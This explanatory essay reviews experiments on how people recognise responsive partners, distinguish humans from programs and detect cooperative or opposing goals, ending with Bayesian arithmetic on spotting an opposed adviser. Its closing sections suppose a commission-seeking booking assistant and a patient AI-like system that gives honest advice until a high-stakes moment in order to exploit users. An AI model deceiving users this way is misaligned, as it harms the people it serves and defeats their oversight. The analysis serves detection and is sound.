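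Both sides can accept the mechanism. If two friends lose each other at a market and both return to the entrance, they meet because of what each of them does, even if neither could have picked the other out in the crowd. Their meeting is a joint achievement, but it would be odd to say that the pair recognised each other before either friend did. Similarly, the pairs in the 2009 experiment succeeded at finding each other, but it is doubtful whether anyone recognised anyone, individually or jointly.

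The awareness ratings are better evidence for the interactionist view, because they depended on whether both players succeeded. But they also fit the view that each person detects responsiveness individually, so the dispute remains open. A person who can do this should have a clearer experience when the partner responds more, and a long, lively exchange could give both players that experience while also leading both to click correctly.

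The 2009 results suggest that people can respond to an agent without recognising it, since they coordinated with a partner whom they could not tell from an unresponsive copy. This matters for detection because a pair's success can make its members seem to know more than they do. However, the experiment had only ten pairs, so it could have missed a modest ability to recognise the partner, and the 2014 game suggests that people do have some ability under other conditions. The experiment also tested only a very simple response, turning back when they felt a touch.

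None of these experiments shows the opposite case, in which people recognise an agent but can't coordinate with it. The mechanism works because both people want to stay in contact, so the experiments also don't suggest that people can cope with an opponent without recognising it. If Ben wanted to avoid Anna, he would keep moving when she touched him, and he would feel much like a lure to her.

### Telling people from programs by touch

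In a Turing test, someone judges whether they are dealing with a person or a machine. The test usually uses written conversation, but Deschamps and colleagues ran one using touch alone. Their 54 participants explored a shorter line, where they could meet only one partner at a time and there was no lure or fixed object. Each had 16 one-minute trials, half with a person and half with a robot, a program that moved a cursor. After each trial, they said which kind of partner they thought they had met.

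Some of the robots moved regardless of what the participant did, while others began to move when the participant touched them. Within each type, a simple robot swept back and forth at a steady rhythm, an intermediate one varied its speed and range, and a complex one also paused now and then.

Overall, participants answered "human" 28 percentage points more often for people than for robots. The gap was 39 points in the group that met simple robots, 31 in the group that met intermediate ones and 13 in the group that met complex ones. Participants could therefore tell people from robots by touch, but less well when the robot was less regular.

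Responding to the participant was not enough to make a robot seem human. Participants rarely mistook the simple responsive robots for people, and were 36 percentage points more likely to answer "human" for the simple robots that ignored them. The responsive robots followed the participant perfectly, turning back at the same pace after every crossing, whereas a person responds with varying delays and sometimes loses contact. Participants were more likely to answer "human" after trials with more variable timing and more frequent breaks in contact, whether or not the partner was a person.

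A robot that tracks someone's cursor is also an agent, so a participant who answers "robot" may still have recognised that they were interacting with an agent. Deschamps and colleagues asked only whether the partner was human, so their experiment can't show how often this happened. Researchers could find out by asking participants after each trial whether the partner was responding to them and whether it was human.

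Deschamps and colleagues also take their results as evidence that recognition is mutual. In 45% of the trials between two people, each judged the other to be human. They calculate that individual tendencies to answer "human" would have produced only 25%. That figure looks too low. Their other figures imply that only one of the two was right in about 35% of trials, so a participant facing a person answered "human" about 62.5% of the time. If the two answered independently, both would be right in about 39% of trials. The remaining excess of about six points is much weaker evidence that the two judgements depend on each other.

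Participants improved with practice, even though no one told them whether their answers were right. Both partners recognised each other in about 30% of trials in the first half of the session and 58% in the second. Participants may have learned what human partners tend to feel like, or pairs may have developed more recognisable ways of interacting when they met again.

In *A Minimal Turing Test*, Barone, Bedia and Gomila (2020) had participants encounter a live person, recorded human movements and an oscillating program, with feedback through sound or through sound and vision. The recording was a useful comparison because it preserved human movement but did not respond to the participant. From the participants' answers and movements, the researchers concluded that people rely on reciprocal contingencies within short time windows, so each party's movements have to affect the other's almost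 at once. They argue that a machine would need to produce such contingencies to pass the test. The touch experiment by Deschamps and colleagues suggests that the machine's responses must also be imperfect.

In *Machine Impostors Can Avoid Human Detection* (Müller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2023), people communicated only by moving a shape around a screen, and some programs that imitated past interactions avoided detection. The programs also made it harder for two people to settle on a shared signal, because a program that has copied the signal can use it too. Reciprocal interaction was still useful for detecting programs, since one that replays old movements can't respond to a new one.

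### When the partner is supposed to cooperate or compete

What people count as human behaviour also depends on what they think the other party wants. In *A Non-Verbal Turing Test* (2011), Pfeiffer, Timmermans and colleagues studied this with eye movements. Participants faced a virtual character on a screen and looked at one of two squares, and the character then looked at the same square or the other one. After six exchanges, participants judged whether another person or a computer program had controlled the character's eyes.

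A program was always in control, while an accomplice of the researchers pretended to be the other player. The program followed the participant's gaze between zero and six times out of six. The experiment therefore measured which behaviour people regard as human, but could not measure how accurately they tell people from programs.

The researchers gave different groups different descriptions of the other player. Participants who were told that he knew nothing about their task were more likely to judge the character human the more often it followed their gaze. Those who were told that he would cooperate by making the task as easy as possible tended to judge it human both when it nearly always followed their gaze and when it nearly always looked away.

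This is a reasonable way to interpret a cooperative partner, who could use either pattern as a signal. Each pattern depends completely on where the participant looks, and a program choosing at random would produce one of them in only 1 of 32 rounds. But participants may not have worked this out. When the researchers gave new groups the same two descriptions and made them add up numbers during the exchanges, the pattern of judgements stayed much the same.

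A third group was told that the other player would compete with them and be paid according to how well he tricked them. In this group, how often the character followed their gaze had no significant effect on their judgements. Only 10% could name a specific criterion they had used, compared with 46% of those with the uninformed partner and 58% of those with the cooperative one.

Pfeiffer and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that people expect a competitor to avoid any recognisable pattern. A competitor who knows that people look for a pattern can withhold it, or make his own behaviour and the program's look alike, so that the pattern is no longer useful evidence. However, the flat average could have other explanations. Some participants may have expected a competitor to follow their gaze and others expected him to look away, and the two tendencies would cancel out. The group had only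 21 members, and the difference between their judgements and those about the uninformed partner fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056).

The program behaved the same way towards all three groups. Participants in the third group knew about the competition only because the researchers had told them, so the experiment shows that a belief about someone's goal can change judgements of humanness. It does not show whether they would have noticed an opposed goal from behaviour alone, as someone might with a virtual partner that moves against them.

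## Can people tell when a live partner works against them?

Pfeiffer and colleagues told their participants that the other player was competing with them. To test whether people can notice opposition on their own, researchers need a partner whose goal they can reverse without changing anything else about it. Scott Kelso and colleagues at Florida Atlantic University built such a partner. A person moves an index finger from side to side in time with a hand on a screen, which a computer program moves in response to the person. By changing the sign of one number, the researchers can make the program steer the hand toward either the rhythm the person is trying to produce or the opposite one.

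*The human dynamic clamp as a paradigm for social interaction* (Dumas, de Guzman and colleagues, 2014) proposed this device as a general tool for studying social behaviour. The name comes from the dynamic clamp, a neuroscience technique that connects a living nerve cell to a simulated one so that each affects the other. In both techniques, the experimenter fixes the settings of one side, which still reacts to the other from moment to moment.

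### How the virtual partner works

The participant moves a small lever with a finger, and a sensor reads the lever's position. The program uses this position to work out where the partner's finger should be next and displays the matching photograph from a set of 119. The photographs change quickly enough to look like a video of a real finger.

The program uses a model of rhythmic movement that Hermann Haken, Kelso and Herbert Bunz published in 1985. They developed it to explain how one person coordinates two fingers, and later work extended it to pairs of people. The model describes the relative phase, φ, which is how far one movement is ahead of the other in its cycle. When φ is 0, both fingers bend and straighten together, a pattern known as in-phase. When φ is π, or half a cycle, one finger bends while the other straightens, which is anti-phase. The relative phase changes at the rate

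dφ/dt = −*a* sin φ − 2*b* sin 2φ

where *a* and *b* are positive constants. The right-hand side is zero at both 0 and π, so a pair in either pattern will stay in it if nothing disturbs them. Whether they return to it after a disturbance depends on the two terms. Near 0, both terms push φ back towards 0, so in-phase is always stable. Near π, the first term pushes φ away and the second pushes it back, and the second is stronger only if 4*b* is greater than *a*. Anti-phase is stable under that condition alone.

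If *a* and *b* are equal, for example, a pair that starts less than about 104° from in-phase will settle into in-phase movement, and a pair that starts further away will settle into anti-phase. Moving faster makes *b* smaller relative to *a*, so the model predicts that anti-phase will break down as people speed up. This fits Hogan and Cass's observation, in a mathematical study of the model, that in-phase is often the simplest pattern to maintain, though stable anti-phase movement is also common.

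Dumas, Lefebvre and colleagues (2018) explain in *The Human Dynamic Clamp* that a computer can't observe relative phase directly. The program therefore uses a version of the model that calculates the partner's movement from the position and speed of both fingers. It multiplies the person's position and speed by a parameter, μ. When μ is 1, the partner responds to the person's actual movement and tends to move in phase with it. When μ is −1, the partner responds to the reverse of that movement and so tends towards anti-phase with the real one. In the equation for relative phase, this changes the sign of the first term in the partner's contribution but not the second, which makes anti-phase the pattern that is always stable.

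The preferred pattern is the partner's goal in the functional sense, and whether it opposes the person's goal depends on what the person wants. In *The Virtual Teacher (VT) Paradigm*, Kostrubiec, Dumas and colleagues (2015) used the same device to help people learn unfamiliar rhythms by drawing them into those rhythms. The learners wanted to learn a new rhythm, so the partner helped them by pulling them away from their habitual one.

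### A partner that was "messing" with people

In *Virtual Partner Interaction (VPI)*, Kelso, de Guzman and colleagues (2009) asked ten people to stay in-phase with a virtual partner that tended toward anti-phase. Each trial lasted 100 seconds. In some trials the partner responded to the person, and in others the researchers switched off its response so that it kept its own rhythm. They classified the coordination in each trial as stable, unstable, or switching in and out of the in-phase pattern.

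| | Stable | Switching | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, opposed partner | 42.5% | 37.5% | 20% |
| Slow, unresponsive partner | 75% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Fast, opposed partner | 2.5% | 32.5% | 65% |
| Fast, unresponsive partner | 2.5% | 42.5% | 55% |

At the slower speed, the partner's opposition made stable coordination much less common. At the faster speed, people almost never achieved it with either kind of partner. Failure is therefore a poor sign of opposition when the task is hard, because people also fail with a metronome.

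In interviews at the end, some participants said that the machine was "messing" with them, which suggests they attributed an opposed goal to something they took to be a machine. However, Kelso and colleagues don't report how many people said this, and every partner that responded to the participants worked against them. Without a cooperative partner for comparison, we can't tell whether people would have said the same about any partner they found difficult.

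Participants also found ways to cope with the partner. As a side effect of its opposition, the partner's movements shrank when someone stayed in-phase with it for long, and small movements were hard to follow. Some participants switched briefly to anti-phase, which restored the partner's movement, and then returned to the pattern they were supposed to keep. Others made their own movements smaller or shifted them to one side, which also kept the partner moving. The instructions mentioned none of these techniques, and Kelso and colleagues saw no indication that anyone had planned them.

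The researchers did not ask about the partner's goal after each trial, so the results don't show whether people can handle an opponent without working out its goal. Pairs in the touch experiments did something similar when they stayed together without recognising each other. Here, though, the participants who coped best may have been the ones who complained that the partner was messing with them.

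The outcome also depended on how strongly the partner responded. In a simulation with the response reversed, the two movements settled a quarter of a cycle apart, halfway between in-phase and anti-phase. Real participants mostly stayed in-phase and spent less time in anti-phase. The partner's influence on them was fairly weak, so they could usually follow their instructions despite it.

### Cooperative or competitive?

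The interviews did not establish how accurately people can judge such a partner. Dumas, Moreau and colleagues (2019) measured this in *The Human Dynamic Clamp Reveals the Fronto-Parietal Network*. Twenty people each completed 80 trials, with instructions to move in-phase in some blocks and anti-phase in others. In each trial, participants moved to a beat for three seconds and then with the partner for ten. The partner cooperated throughout, competed throughout, or switched halfway from one to the other.

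A cooperative partner preferred the pattern that the participant was supposed to produce, and a competitive one preferred the other pattern. A partner that preferred the in-phase pattern was therefore cooperative in one block and competitive in the next. This strengthens the design because no way of moving was a sign of opposition in itself, so participants had to relate the partner's behaviour to their own goal to judge it.

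After each trial, participants saw a reminder of the pattern they had been asked to produce, then rated how cooperative or competitive their partner had been early on and later. They were correct 80.3% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. They mistook a competitive partner for a cooperative one in 10.6% of judgements and made the opposite mistake in 9.1%.

Zhang, Dumas and colleagues (2016) reported on the same experiment in *Enhanced emotional responses during social coordination with a virtual partner*, so the two papers are not independent evidence. Zhang and colleagues count 21 participants, who were right about 84.3% of cooperative periods and 77.6% of competitive ones. For detecting competition, that is a hit rate of about 78% and a false alarm rate of about 16%. People can evidently tell a partner that shares their goal from one that opposes it after only a few seconds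 of movement.

It is less certain what the participants were distinguishing. The researchers had made the partner's response much stronger than in 2009 so that it would prevail when the two goals conflicted, and it nearly always did. The pattern that emerged had a correlation of 0.99 with the partner's preferred pattern, but only 0.03 with the participant's instructions. A participant could therefore answer correctly by checking whether the pair had ended up in the instructed pattern and calling the partner competitive if they had not.

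That question is about success, which is only indirect evidence of someone's goal. The experiment didn't include an incompetent partner who tries to produce the right pattern and fails, or a weak opponent who tries to prevent it and fails. If participants called the first cooperative and the second competitive, this would show that they were judging the partner's goal.

Participants also used the outcome less than they could have. With a correlation of 0.99, someone who correctly identified the pattern every time and compared it with the instructions would have been right in more than 99% of cases. This may be partly because the pattern was often unsteady. Coordination was stable by the researchers' criterion in only 52.9% of periods, and participants may find it hard to identify a rhythm when their finger drifts in and out of it.

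Coordination was less stable with a competitive partner, so instability was itself a clue. The correlation of 0.28 that Zhang and colleagues report implies that about 67% of cooperative periods and 39% of competitive ones were stable. Someone who labelled every stable period cooperative and every unstable one competitive would have been right about 64% of the time. Participants did better than this, so they probably noticed more than how stable the coordination was.

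### Does better coordination help?

Participants who coordinated more steadily also judged the partner more accurately (*r* = 0.51). Dumas and colleagues interpret this as a link between movement and the understanding of intentions. With 20 people, the 95% interval runs from about 0.09 to 0.78, so the relationship could be anywhere from very weak to very strong.

It is also unclear whether moving steadily helps people judge their partner or the reverse. Steady movement makes it easier to see what the partner is doing, just as a driver notices a pull on the steering wheel more easily when holding it still. But participants who understand early on that the partner is competing may stop fighting it and so move more steadily. Attention could explain the correlation even if neither affects the other, since people who concentrate should do better at both tasks. Researchers could test the first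 explanation by making some participants' movements less steady, perhaps with a slight resistance in the lever, and checking whether their judgements got worse.

The correlation suggests that goal attribution and coordination are related in this task. Participants who correctly identified a competitor still could not produce the pattern they were supposed to, because the partner was too strong. Their failure is therefore weak evidence about whether the two abilities are separate. A fair test would need a partner that some people could overcome.

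### Partners that changed sides

Dumas and colleagues use the word "treachery" for trials in which the partner first cooperated with an in-phase movement and then switched to opposing it. Participants rated these partners as the most competitive during the second half. They generally rated partners as less cooperative when their own task was anti-phase, the harder pattern, but this order reversed after a betrayal.

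One explanation is that participants who have just been moving easily with a partner can compare the new difficulty with what came before. They can tell that it comes from the partner because the task has not changed. Someone who faces a competitor from the beginning might blame the task or their own clumsiness. Coordination was also least stable in the second half of trials with a switch, so participants may have been reacting to a greater disruption.

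The ratings show how competitive the partner seemed afterwards, but not how soon participants noticed the change. The researchers could have measured this by asking participants to press a pedal as soon as the partner turned against them. The statistics also call for some caution, because the published effect sizes correspond to an analysis that treats 320 averages, 16 from each participant, as if they came from 320 different people. Such an analysis doesn't account for how much the effect varies between individuals. Even with such an analysis, the general finding that partners who changed seemed less cooperative was only just significant (p = 0.04).

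### Was it a person?

Participants also had to say whether the partner was a human or a machine. Before the experiment, the researchers showed them that someone outside the room could control the hand on the screen with a second lever, and told them this would sometimes happen. The program actually controlled the hand in every trial, but participants judged the partner to be human 47.3% of the time.

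As in the gaze experiment, the partner was never human, so this figure shows only how often people accepted a program as human after being led to expect some humans. In their judgements of cooperation, participants were usually right about what the partner was trying to do, even though they were wrong about whether it was human in nearly half the trials. People can evidently recognise a partner's goal without correctly judging whether the partner is human.

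It is harder to say whether one judgement influences the other. Competitive partners seemed human slightly less often than cooperative ones, mainly because of the partners that competed throughout. Zhang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.057 between cooperation and humanness, or a difference of about six percentage points. The poster *Probing self~other coordination dynamics with the human dynamic clamp* adds that participants were especially likely to judge a partner human when it cooperated in the anti-phase task. Perhaps they took help with the harder pattern as a sign of an attentive person.

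Humanness ratings were related to whether the partner really cooperated, but not to whether participants thought it did or to how stable the coordination was. If humanness ratings were independent of perceived cooperativeness, as Dumas and colleagues conclude, participants must have picked up some feature of cooperative movement that affected their judgement of humanness but not their judgement of cooperativeness.

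The null result is too weak to support that conclusion. Perceived and actual cooperation matched in about 80% of judgements. If actual cooperation raised the share of "human" answers by six points and perceived cooperation had no effect of its own, that share should still be three to four points higher for partners who seemed cooperative than for those who seemed competitive. An experiment with 20 people would probably miss a difference that small. The findings rule out a strong link between seeming cooperative and seeming human, but a modest one could easily exist.

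Dumas and colleagues also recorded brain activity during the task. Activity at the back and front of the brain was more closely synchronised both when participants judged the partner to be human and when the partner cooperated. The researchers did not correct these comparisons for the large number of connections they tested, so the recordings don't show whether the two judgements depend on the same processes.

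None of the studies asked participants whether the partner was responding to them, so this research doesn't test agent recognition, even though the device is well suited to it. Kelso and colleagues already had trials with a responsive partner and trials with an unresponsive one, and only needed to ask participants which kind each trial was.

### Emotional responses

People sometimes report sensing that something is wrong before they can say what. If a partner's opposition produced such a feeling, it might show up in the body even when the person misjudged the partner. Zhang and colleagues looked for emotional arousal by measuring changes in electrical potential on participants' left palms, which reflect sweat gland activity. To check the measure, they played sudden loud sounds, which produced responses about three times as large as the activity recorded at rest.

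They predicted that a competitive partner would cause more arousal than a cooperative one, but found no significant difference. Arousal was higher when participants judged the partner to be human and when coordination was stable. While participants were answering the questions, arousal was also higher if the partner had changed sides and they judged it to be human.

This is some evidence against a general bodily alarm response to opposition, but skin potential shows only how strong an emotion is. Pleasure at moving well with a cooperative partner and annoyance at a competitive one could raise it equally. The link with humanness is also ambiguous, because people may react more strongly to a partner they believe is human, or may decide that a partner is human because the exchange was exciting. Participants answered only after the movement had ended, so the excitement could have come first.

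### Autistic and non-autistic participants

A group that finds one part of the task difficult and another easy would be better evidence of a dissociation. Baillin, Lefebvre and colleagues (2020) compared 113 autistic participants with 42 non-autistic ones in *Interactive Psychometrics for Autism With the Human Dynamic Clamp*. The participants were 5 to 25 years old, and each completed 40 trials. The researchers told them that half of their partners would be real people of the same age and sex.

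Autistic participants' motor scores were half a standard deviation lower than the other group's (p = 0.0029). Their scores for identifying the partner's intention were 0.12 standard deviations lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.49). Their humanness scores did not detectably differ either (p = 0.19).

These results do not establish a dissociation between movement and goal attribution, because a significant group difference on one score and a non-significant difference on another do not show that the two differences are unequal. Given the group sizes, the 95% interval for the difference in intention scores runs from roughly half a standard deviation lower in the autistic group to a quarter higher, so the gap could be about as large as the one in motor scores. The two gaps differ by 0.38 standard deviations, which could arise by chance unless the scores are closely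 correlated.

The motor score is also narrower than its name suggests, because it only compares the size of the participant's movements with the size of the partner's. A separate score measured the timing of their coordination, and the groups did not detectably differ on it (p = 0.12). So even a clear dissociation between goal attribution and the motor score would not have shown whether someone can coordinate badly and still recognise an opponent.

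Age also complicates the comparison, because the autistic participants were 11 years old on average and the others 16, and older participants were better at identifying the partner's intention (*r* = 0.30). Baillin and colleagues corrected for this by modelling how scores changed with age in the non-autistic group. That group had only 42 members, most of them older than the typical autistic participant, so the model had little data at the ages where the correction mattered most.

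Autistic participants' scores suggested that they understood the task better than the others did, but Baillin and colleagues suspect that this was a false positive. Some of the children may have moved in-phase with the partner whatever their instructions were, and the score could have counted this as understanding.

### Is opposition harder to recognise than cooperation?

Baillin and colleagues found that participants identified the partner's intention more easily when it cooperated. *Are you messing with me?*, an earlier poster from the same line of research, instead reports that people attributed intentions better when the partner was competitive, when it responded to them strongly and when it changed its intention. Zhang and colleagues' results are consistent with Baillin and colleagues' finding, since participants were right about more of the cooperative periods than the competitive ones.

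The two claims may conflict less than they seem to. A participant who calls every partner cooperative will identify every cooperative one without any skill, and someone who distrusts every adviser will likewise catch every opposed one. With two kinds of partner and two possible answers, a difference in accuracy between the kinds mainly reflects which answer people favour. Participants in the experiment that Zhang and colleagues analysed answered "cooperative" 54.8% of the time, so a slight preference for that answer could account for much of the difference.

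People's preferred answer might well vary between experiments. Children in a hospital study may tend to think well of an unknown playmate, while adults who have just struggled with a forceful partner may tend to blame it. The strength of the partner's response may also matter, because a weak opponent gives people less evidence that it is opposing them. The poster's abstract gives no accuracy figures, so readers cannot check which explanation is correct.

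Researchers could add a third kind of partner that kept its own rhythm and had no preference between the patterns. They could then measure separately how well people distinguish cooperation from neutrality and competition from neutrality. Until someone does this, the evidence doesn't show whether cooperation or competition is easier to recognise.

### Beyond finger movements

An accuracy of about 80% is impressive for such short encounters, but the conditions were unusually favourable. Participants knew exactly what their goal was, because the researchers had given it to them and reminded them of it before they judged the partner. They could also see within seconds whether they were achieving it. By contrast, a traveller who takes a website's advice about flights may be unsure how much she cares about legroom, and may never learn that there was a cheaper flight.

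Participants were also looking for opposition, because the researchers told them beforehand that the partner might not share their intention and asked about it after every trial. Only the 2009 interviews come close to showing what people notice without such prompting, and they show only that some people complained. The partner also did nothing to hide its preference, whereas an adversary that hides its opposition might cooperate until it matters.

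Most importantly, the partner was competitive in about half of all periods, so a participant who suspected it was usually right. At that base rate, the hit and false alarm rates from Zhang and colleagues imply that about 83% of accusations would be correct. If only one partner in 20 were competitive, the same rates would produce about 39 hits and 149 false alarms in 1,000 encounters, and only 21% of accusations would be correct.

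People would probably become less suspicious if most of their partners cooperated. They would make fewer false accusations but miss more real opponents. An experiment could test this by giving participants a long series of cooperative partners, inserting a few competitive ones without warning, and asking at the end whether anything had seemed odd.

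## When does behaviour reveal an opposed goal?

Someone who begins to doubt an adviser usually has less evidence than the people who moved with the virtual partner. She sees some of what the adviser does and has to infer a goal that would explain it. Her success depends on her skill and on how much the adviser's actions differ from those of an honest one. With a few assumptions, we can calculate how much evidence the adviser's behaviour contains, which limits what any observer can learn from it.

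### Working back from actions to goals

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed a mathematical account of how people infer goals. Planning starts with a goal and arrives at actions, as when someone who wants to catch a train picks a route to the station. Inverse planning starts with the route and arrives at the station. The observer assumes that actions serve a goal fairly efficiently and applies Bayes' rule:

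P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is the prior, or how probable the goal seemed before anyone acted. P(actions | goal) is the likelihood, or how probable these actions would be if the agent had that goal. The observer multiplies the two for each goal she is considering, then scales the results so they add up to 1.

The likelihood depends on how competent the observer takes the agent to be. In the model, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(*β* × value), where an action has a higher value if reaching the goal through it takes less effort, and *β* measures how reliably the agent picks the better option. If one step's value is one unit higher than another's, an agent with a *β* of 2 takes the better step about 7.4 times as often, and one with a *β* of 0.5 only about 1.6 times as often. A detour is therefore strong evidence against a goal if the agent is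 competent, but weak evidence if it often makes mistakes.

To test the model, Baker and colleagues showed 16 people a film of a dot moving through a maze with three lettered destinations. They stopped the film partway and asked how likely the dot was to be heading for each destination. Some mazes had a wall with a gap in it. When the dot went around the wall instead of through the gap, participants thought it less likely to be heading for the destination that the gap led to. When the wall was solid, the same path did not make that destination seem less likely, because there was no shortcut to take.

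The best version of the model, which let the agent change its goal occasionally, correlated at 0.97 with participants' average ratings, but a crude rule based only on the dot's latest move reached 0.96, because in most of the films that move pointed to the right answer. When the latest move fitted two destinations equally well, participants relied on the earlier path and rated one destination nearly twice as likely as the other, while the crude rule gave both about the same rating.

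In a second experiment, participants saw a longer path and judged what the dot's goal had been at an earlier point. The version with changeable goals again matched their judgements well (0.95), while the version with a single fixed goal matched them poorly (0.57). People seem to remember what an agent has done and still accept that its goal may have changed. This would help them notice when an ally changes sides, because an observer who treats goals as fixed keeps explaining new behaviour by the old goal.

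The participants had a lot of help. The researchers told them that each dot was an alien with somewhere to go, marked the possible destinations and left the dot's trail on the screen. The task measured how people choose among goals they are given, which is easier than thinking of one themselves.

### A goal about someone else's goal

None of those destinations was good or bad for anybody. Ullman, Baker and colleagues, in *Help or Hinder*, extended the model to agents that care how another agent fares. They defined the reward of such an agent as

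reward = *ρ* × (the other agent's expected reward) − (the cost of acting)

A helper has a positive *ρ* and a hinderer a negative one. The size of *ρ* determines how much effort the agent will put into helping or hindering. Under this definition, any action can count as help if it brings the other agent closer to what it wants, including clearing a path, giving a push or stepping aside.

Twenty adults watched films in which a small character and a large one moved around a maze containing a flower and a tree. The large character could push the small one and, in half the scenarios, a boulder. Each of the 24 scenarios appeared in four lengths. After every film, participants chose whether the large character wanted the flower, wanted the tree, or meant to help or hinder the small one. Ullman and colleagues compared these answers with the predictions of an inverse planning model and a model that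 used ten visual cues, such as distances and changes in speed.

| Goal of the large character | Correlation with inverse planning | Correlation with visual cues |
|---|---|---|
| Flower | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Tree | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Helping | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Hindering | 0.81 | 0.66 |

Visual cues predicted judgements about objects slightly better than inverse planning did, but inverse planning predicted judgements about helping and hindering clearly better. Part of this advantage may come from the choice of cues. They included the small character's distance from the flower and the tree, but not whether that distance was growing or shrinking, which is an obvious sign of whether someone is helping or hindering it.

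The films also show that evidence of an opposed goal can appear suddenly. In one, the large character wandered across the flower and the tree, which fitted several goals. It then took a single step that blocked the small character's path, and both the participants' judgements and the inverse planning model's estimates shifted sharply towards hindering. By the end of the full-length films, the goal that participants favoured was also the model's most probable goal in 23 of 24 scenarios.

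These figures measure how closely people's judgments match a model's, not how often people are right. They are good evidence that people reason about hindering in roughly this way. People and the model sometimes disagreed, though. For example, when the large character nudged the small one a step towards a flower it had almost reached, people judged this as help. The model did not classify it as help, because a helper did not need to make the effort.

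The studies with the virtual partner left open whether people were judging its goal or only whether the joint movement had succeeded. Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg separated the two in *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making*. A red character had to reach a star in a maze in limited time while a blue one, which could move boxes, tried to help or hinder it. In some films, red succeeded although blue tried to hinder it, or failed although blue tried to help. Participants' ratings of blue's intention still followed an inverse planning model closely (*r* = 0.93). Onlookers can evidently recognise a failed attempt to hinder, at least when they see the whole maze and know what red wants.

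### How many pieces of advice does it take?

A hinderer with a negative *ρ* gains from the other party's loss, but advisers with opposed goals rarely gain from the loss itself. A flight-booking assistant that seeks commission may give no weight to the traveller's interests, but it harms her only when the best flight for her and the best-paying one differ. The rest of the time its advice is as good as an honest assistant's. This makes it much harder to identify than the hinderer, as some arithmetic with invented numbers illustrates.

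Suppose 5% of advisers are opposed to the user, and an honest adviser gives bad advice 20% of the time by mistake. An opposed adviser gives bad advice 60% of the time if it is blatant and 25% of the time if it is subtle. The user knows these rates and finds out whether each piece of advice was good.

She starts with odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19, that her adviser is opposed. Each piece of advice multiplies those odds by the probability that an opposed adviser would give it, divided by the probability that an honest one would. To reach even odds, these ratios must multiply to 19. It is easier to add their logarithms, which must total ln 19, or about 2.944.

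| | Blatant opponent (60% bad) | Subtle opponent (25% bad) |
|---|---|---|
| Bad advice multiplies the odds by | 0.60 / 0.20 = 3 | 0.25 / 0.20 = 1.25 |
| Good advice multiplies the odds by | 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.5 | 0.75 / 0.80 = 0.9375 |
| Average gain per piece, in logarithms | 0.60 ln 3 + 0.40 ln 0.5 = 0.382 | 0.25 ln 1.25 + 0.75 ln 0.9375 = 0.00738 |
| Pieces needed for 2.944 | about 8 | about 400 |

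The subtle opponent's rate of bad advice exceeds the honest rate by 5 points, while the blatant one's exceeds it by 40. The subtle opponent's gap is an eighth as large, but the user needs about 50 times as many pieces of advice to reach even odds, because the evidence in each piece shrinks roughly with the square of the gap. By then, the subtle opponent will have given about 20 more pieces of bad advice than an honest adviser would have, compared with about three for the blatant one. The slower approach can therefore be more dangerous, as with the indirect pursuers in the chasing displays.

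Even odds don't justify an accusation, since the user would be wrong half the time. To be 95% sure, she needs twice as much evidence, or about 16 pieces of advice from the blatant opponent and 800 from the other. These figures are averages, so some opponents take longer to detect. In the blatant case, the odds after eight pieces of advice favour opposition only if at least five were bad, which happens with about 59% of blatant opponents and 1% of honest advisers.

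The calculation describes someone who weighs all the evidence perfectly, which people may not do. In a later experiment by Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg, participants who watched blue hinder red twice in exactly the same way were more divided about blue's intention than participants who saw it only once. The researchers found this result puzzling.

### Learning which advice was bad

All these figures assume that the user learns which advice was bad. If she never does, the adviser's record gives her no evidence, however long it is. If she learns whether the advice was bad for only a random tenth of the pieces, she needs ten times as many, or about 80 from the blatant opponent and 4,000 from the subtle one.

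Mistaken feedback also weakens the evidence. Suppose the user gets feedback on every piece of advice but misjudges a fifth of the pieces, mistaking good advice for bad or bad for good. The blatant opponent then appears to be wrong 56% of the time and the honest adviser 32%, so she needs about 24 pieces of advice to tell them apart. The subtle opponent appears to be wrong 35% of the time, and she needs about 1,450 pieces to tell it from the honest adviser.

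Real feedback can be worse than this, because what people learn often depends on what they did. A traveller who takes the recommended flight finds out whether the seat was comfortable, but not what she would have paid on another website. It may take years to find out that medical or financial advice was wrong. A user can get around the problem by checking some recommendations independently, and she may learn more from ten careful checks than from following a hundred recommendations without checking them.

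### Opponents that behave like allies

An opponent can avoid revealing its goal by giving exactly the advice an honest adviser would give until a decisive moment. Until then, each piece of advice is equally probable whether the adviser is honest or opposed, so it leaves the odds unchanged. If the probability of opposition starts at 5%, it is still 5% after 8 or 8,000 pieces of advice.

A good record may make a user too confident that her adviser is not opposed to her. Suppose she considers only blatant opponents, and her adviser gives ten pieces of advice, two of them bad, which is the average for an honest adviser. Each bad piece triples the odds of opposition and each good piece halves them, so she multiplies the odds by 3² × 0.5⁸, and the probability of opposition falls from 5% to about 0.2%. If a fifth of opponents are patient, the correct probability is a little over 1%. Good behaviour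 rules out blatant opponents but not patient ones, so her confidence should stop rising once only patient ones are left.

A system with opposed goals that waits for a better chance to exploit a user has to give honest advice in the meantime, so it forgoes smaller gains. An adviser that earns a small commission on every sale gains little by waiting, while one that can recommend cheap flights for years and then suggest where to invest a pension may gain a lot. Users therefore have more reason to look for evidence beyond an adviser's record when a decision has much higher stakes than earlier ones.

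People do recognise this kind of deception once it is over. Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg programmed some blue characters to hinder red while appearing to help. One walked to a box and picked it up, as if to clear the way, then left it where it was, so red had to turn back and ran out of time. Participants generally recognised that blue was hindering red, and some remarked on how crafty blue had been. But they judged blue after watching the whole episode, when red had already lost, so the experiment does not show that anyone would have been suspicious while blue was walking towards the box.

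### When honest mistakes look like opposition

A user who underestimates how often honest advisers err will come to distrust them. Suppose she believes that honest advisers give bad advice 10% of the time and opposed ones 25%, when the real rate for honest advisers is 20%. An honest adviser's record will then look to her more like an opponent's, and after about 80 pieces of advice she will on average consider him as likely as not to be opposed. Further advice will only make her surer, because more evidence evens out bad luck but doesn't correct her estimate of how often honest advisers err.

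The opposite mistake makes opponents harder to detect. Someone who thinks advisers are generally incompetent, like an observer who assumes a low *β*, can attribute almost any bad advice to error.

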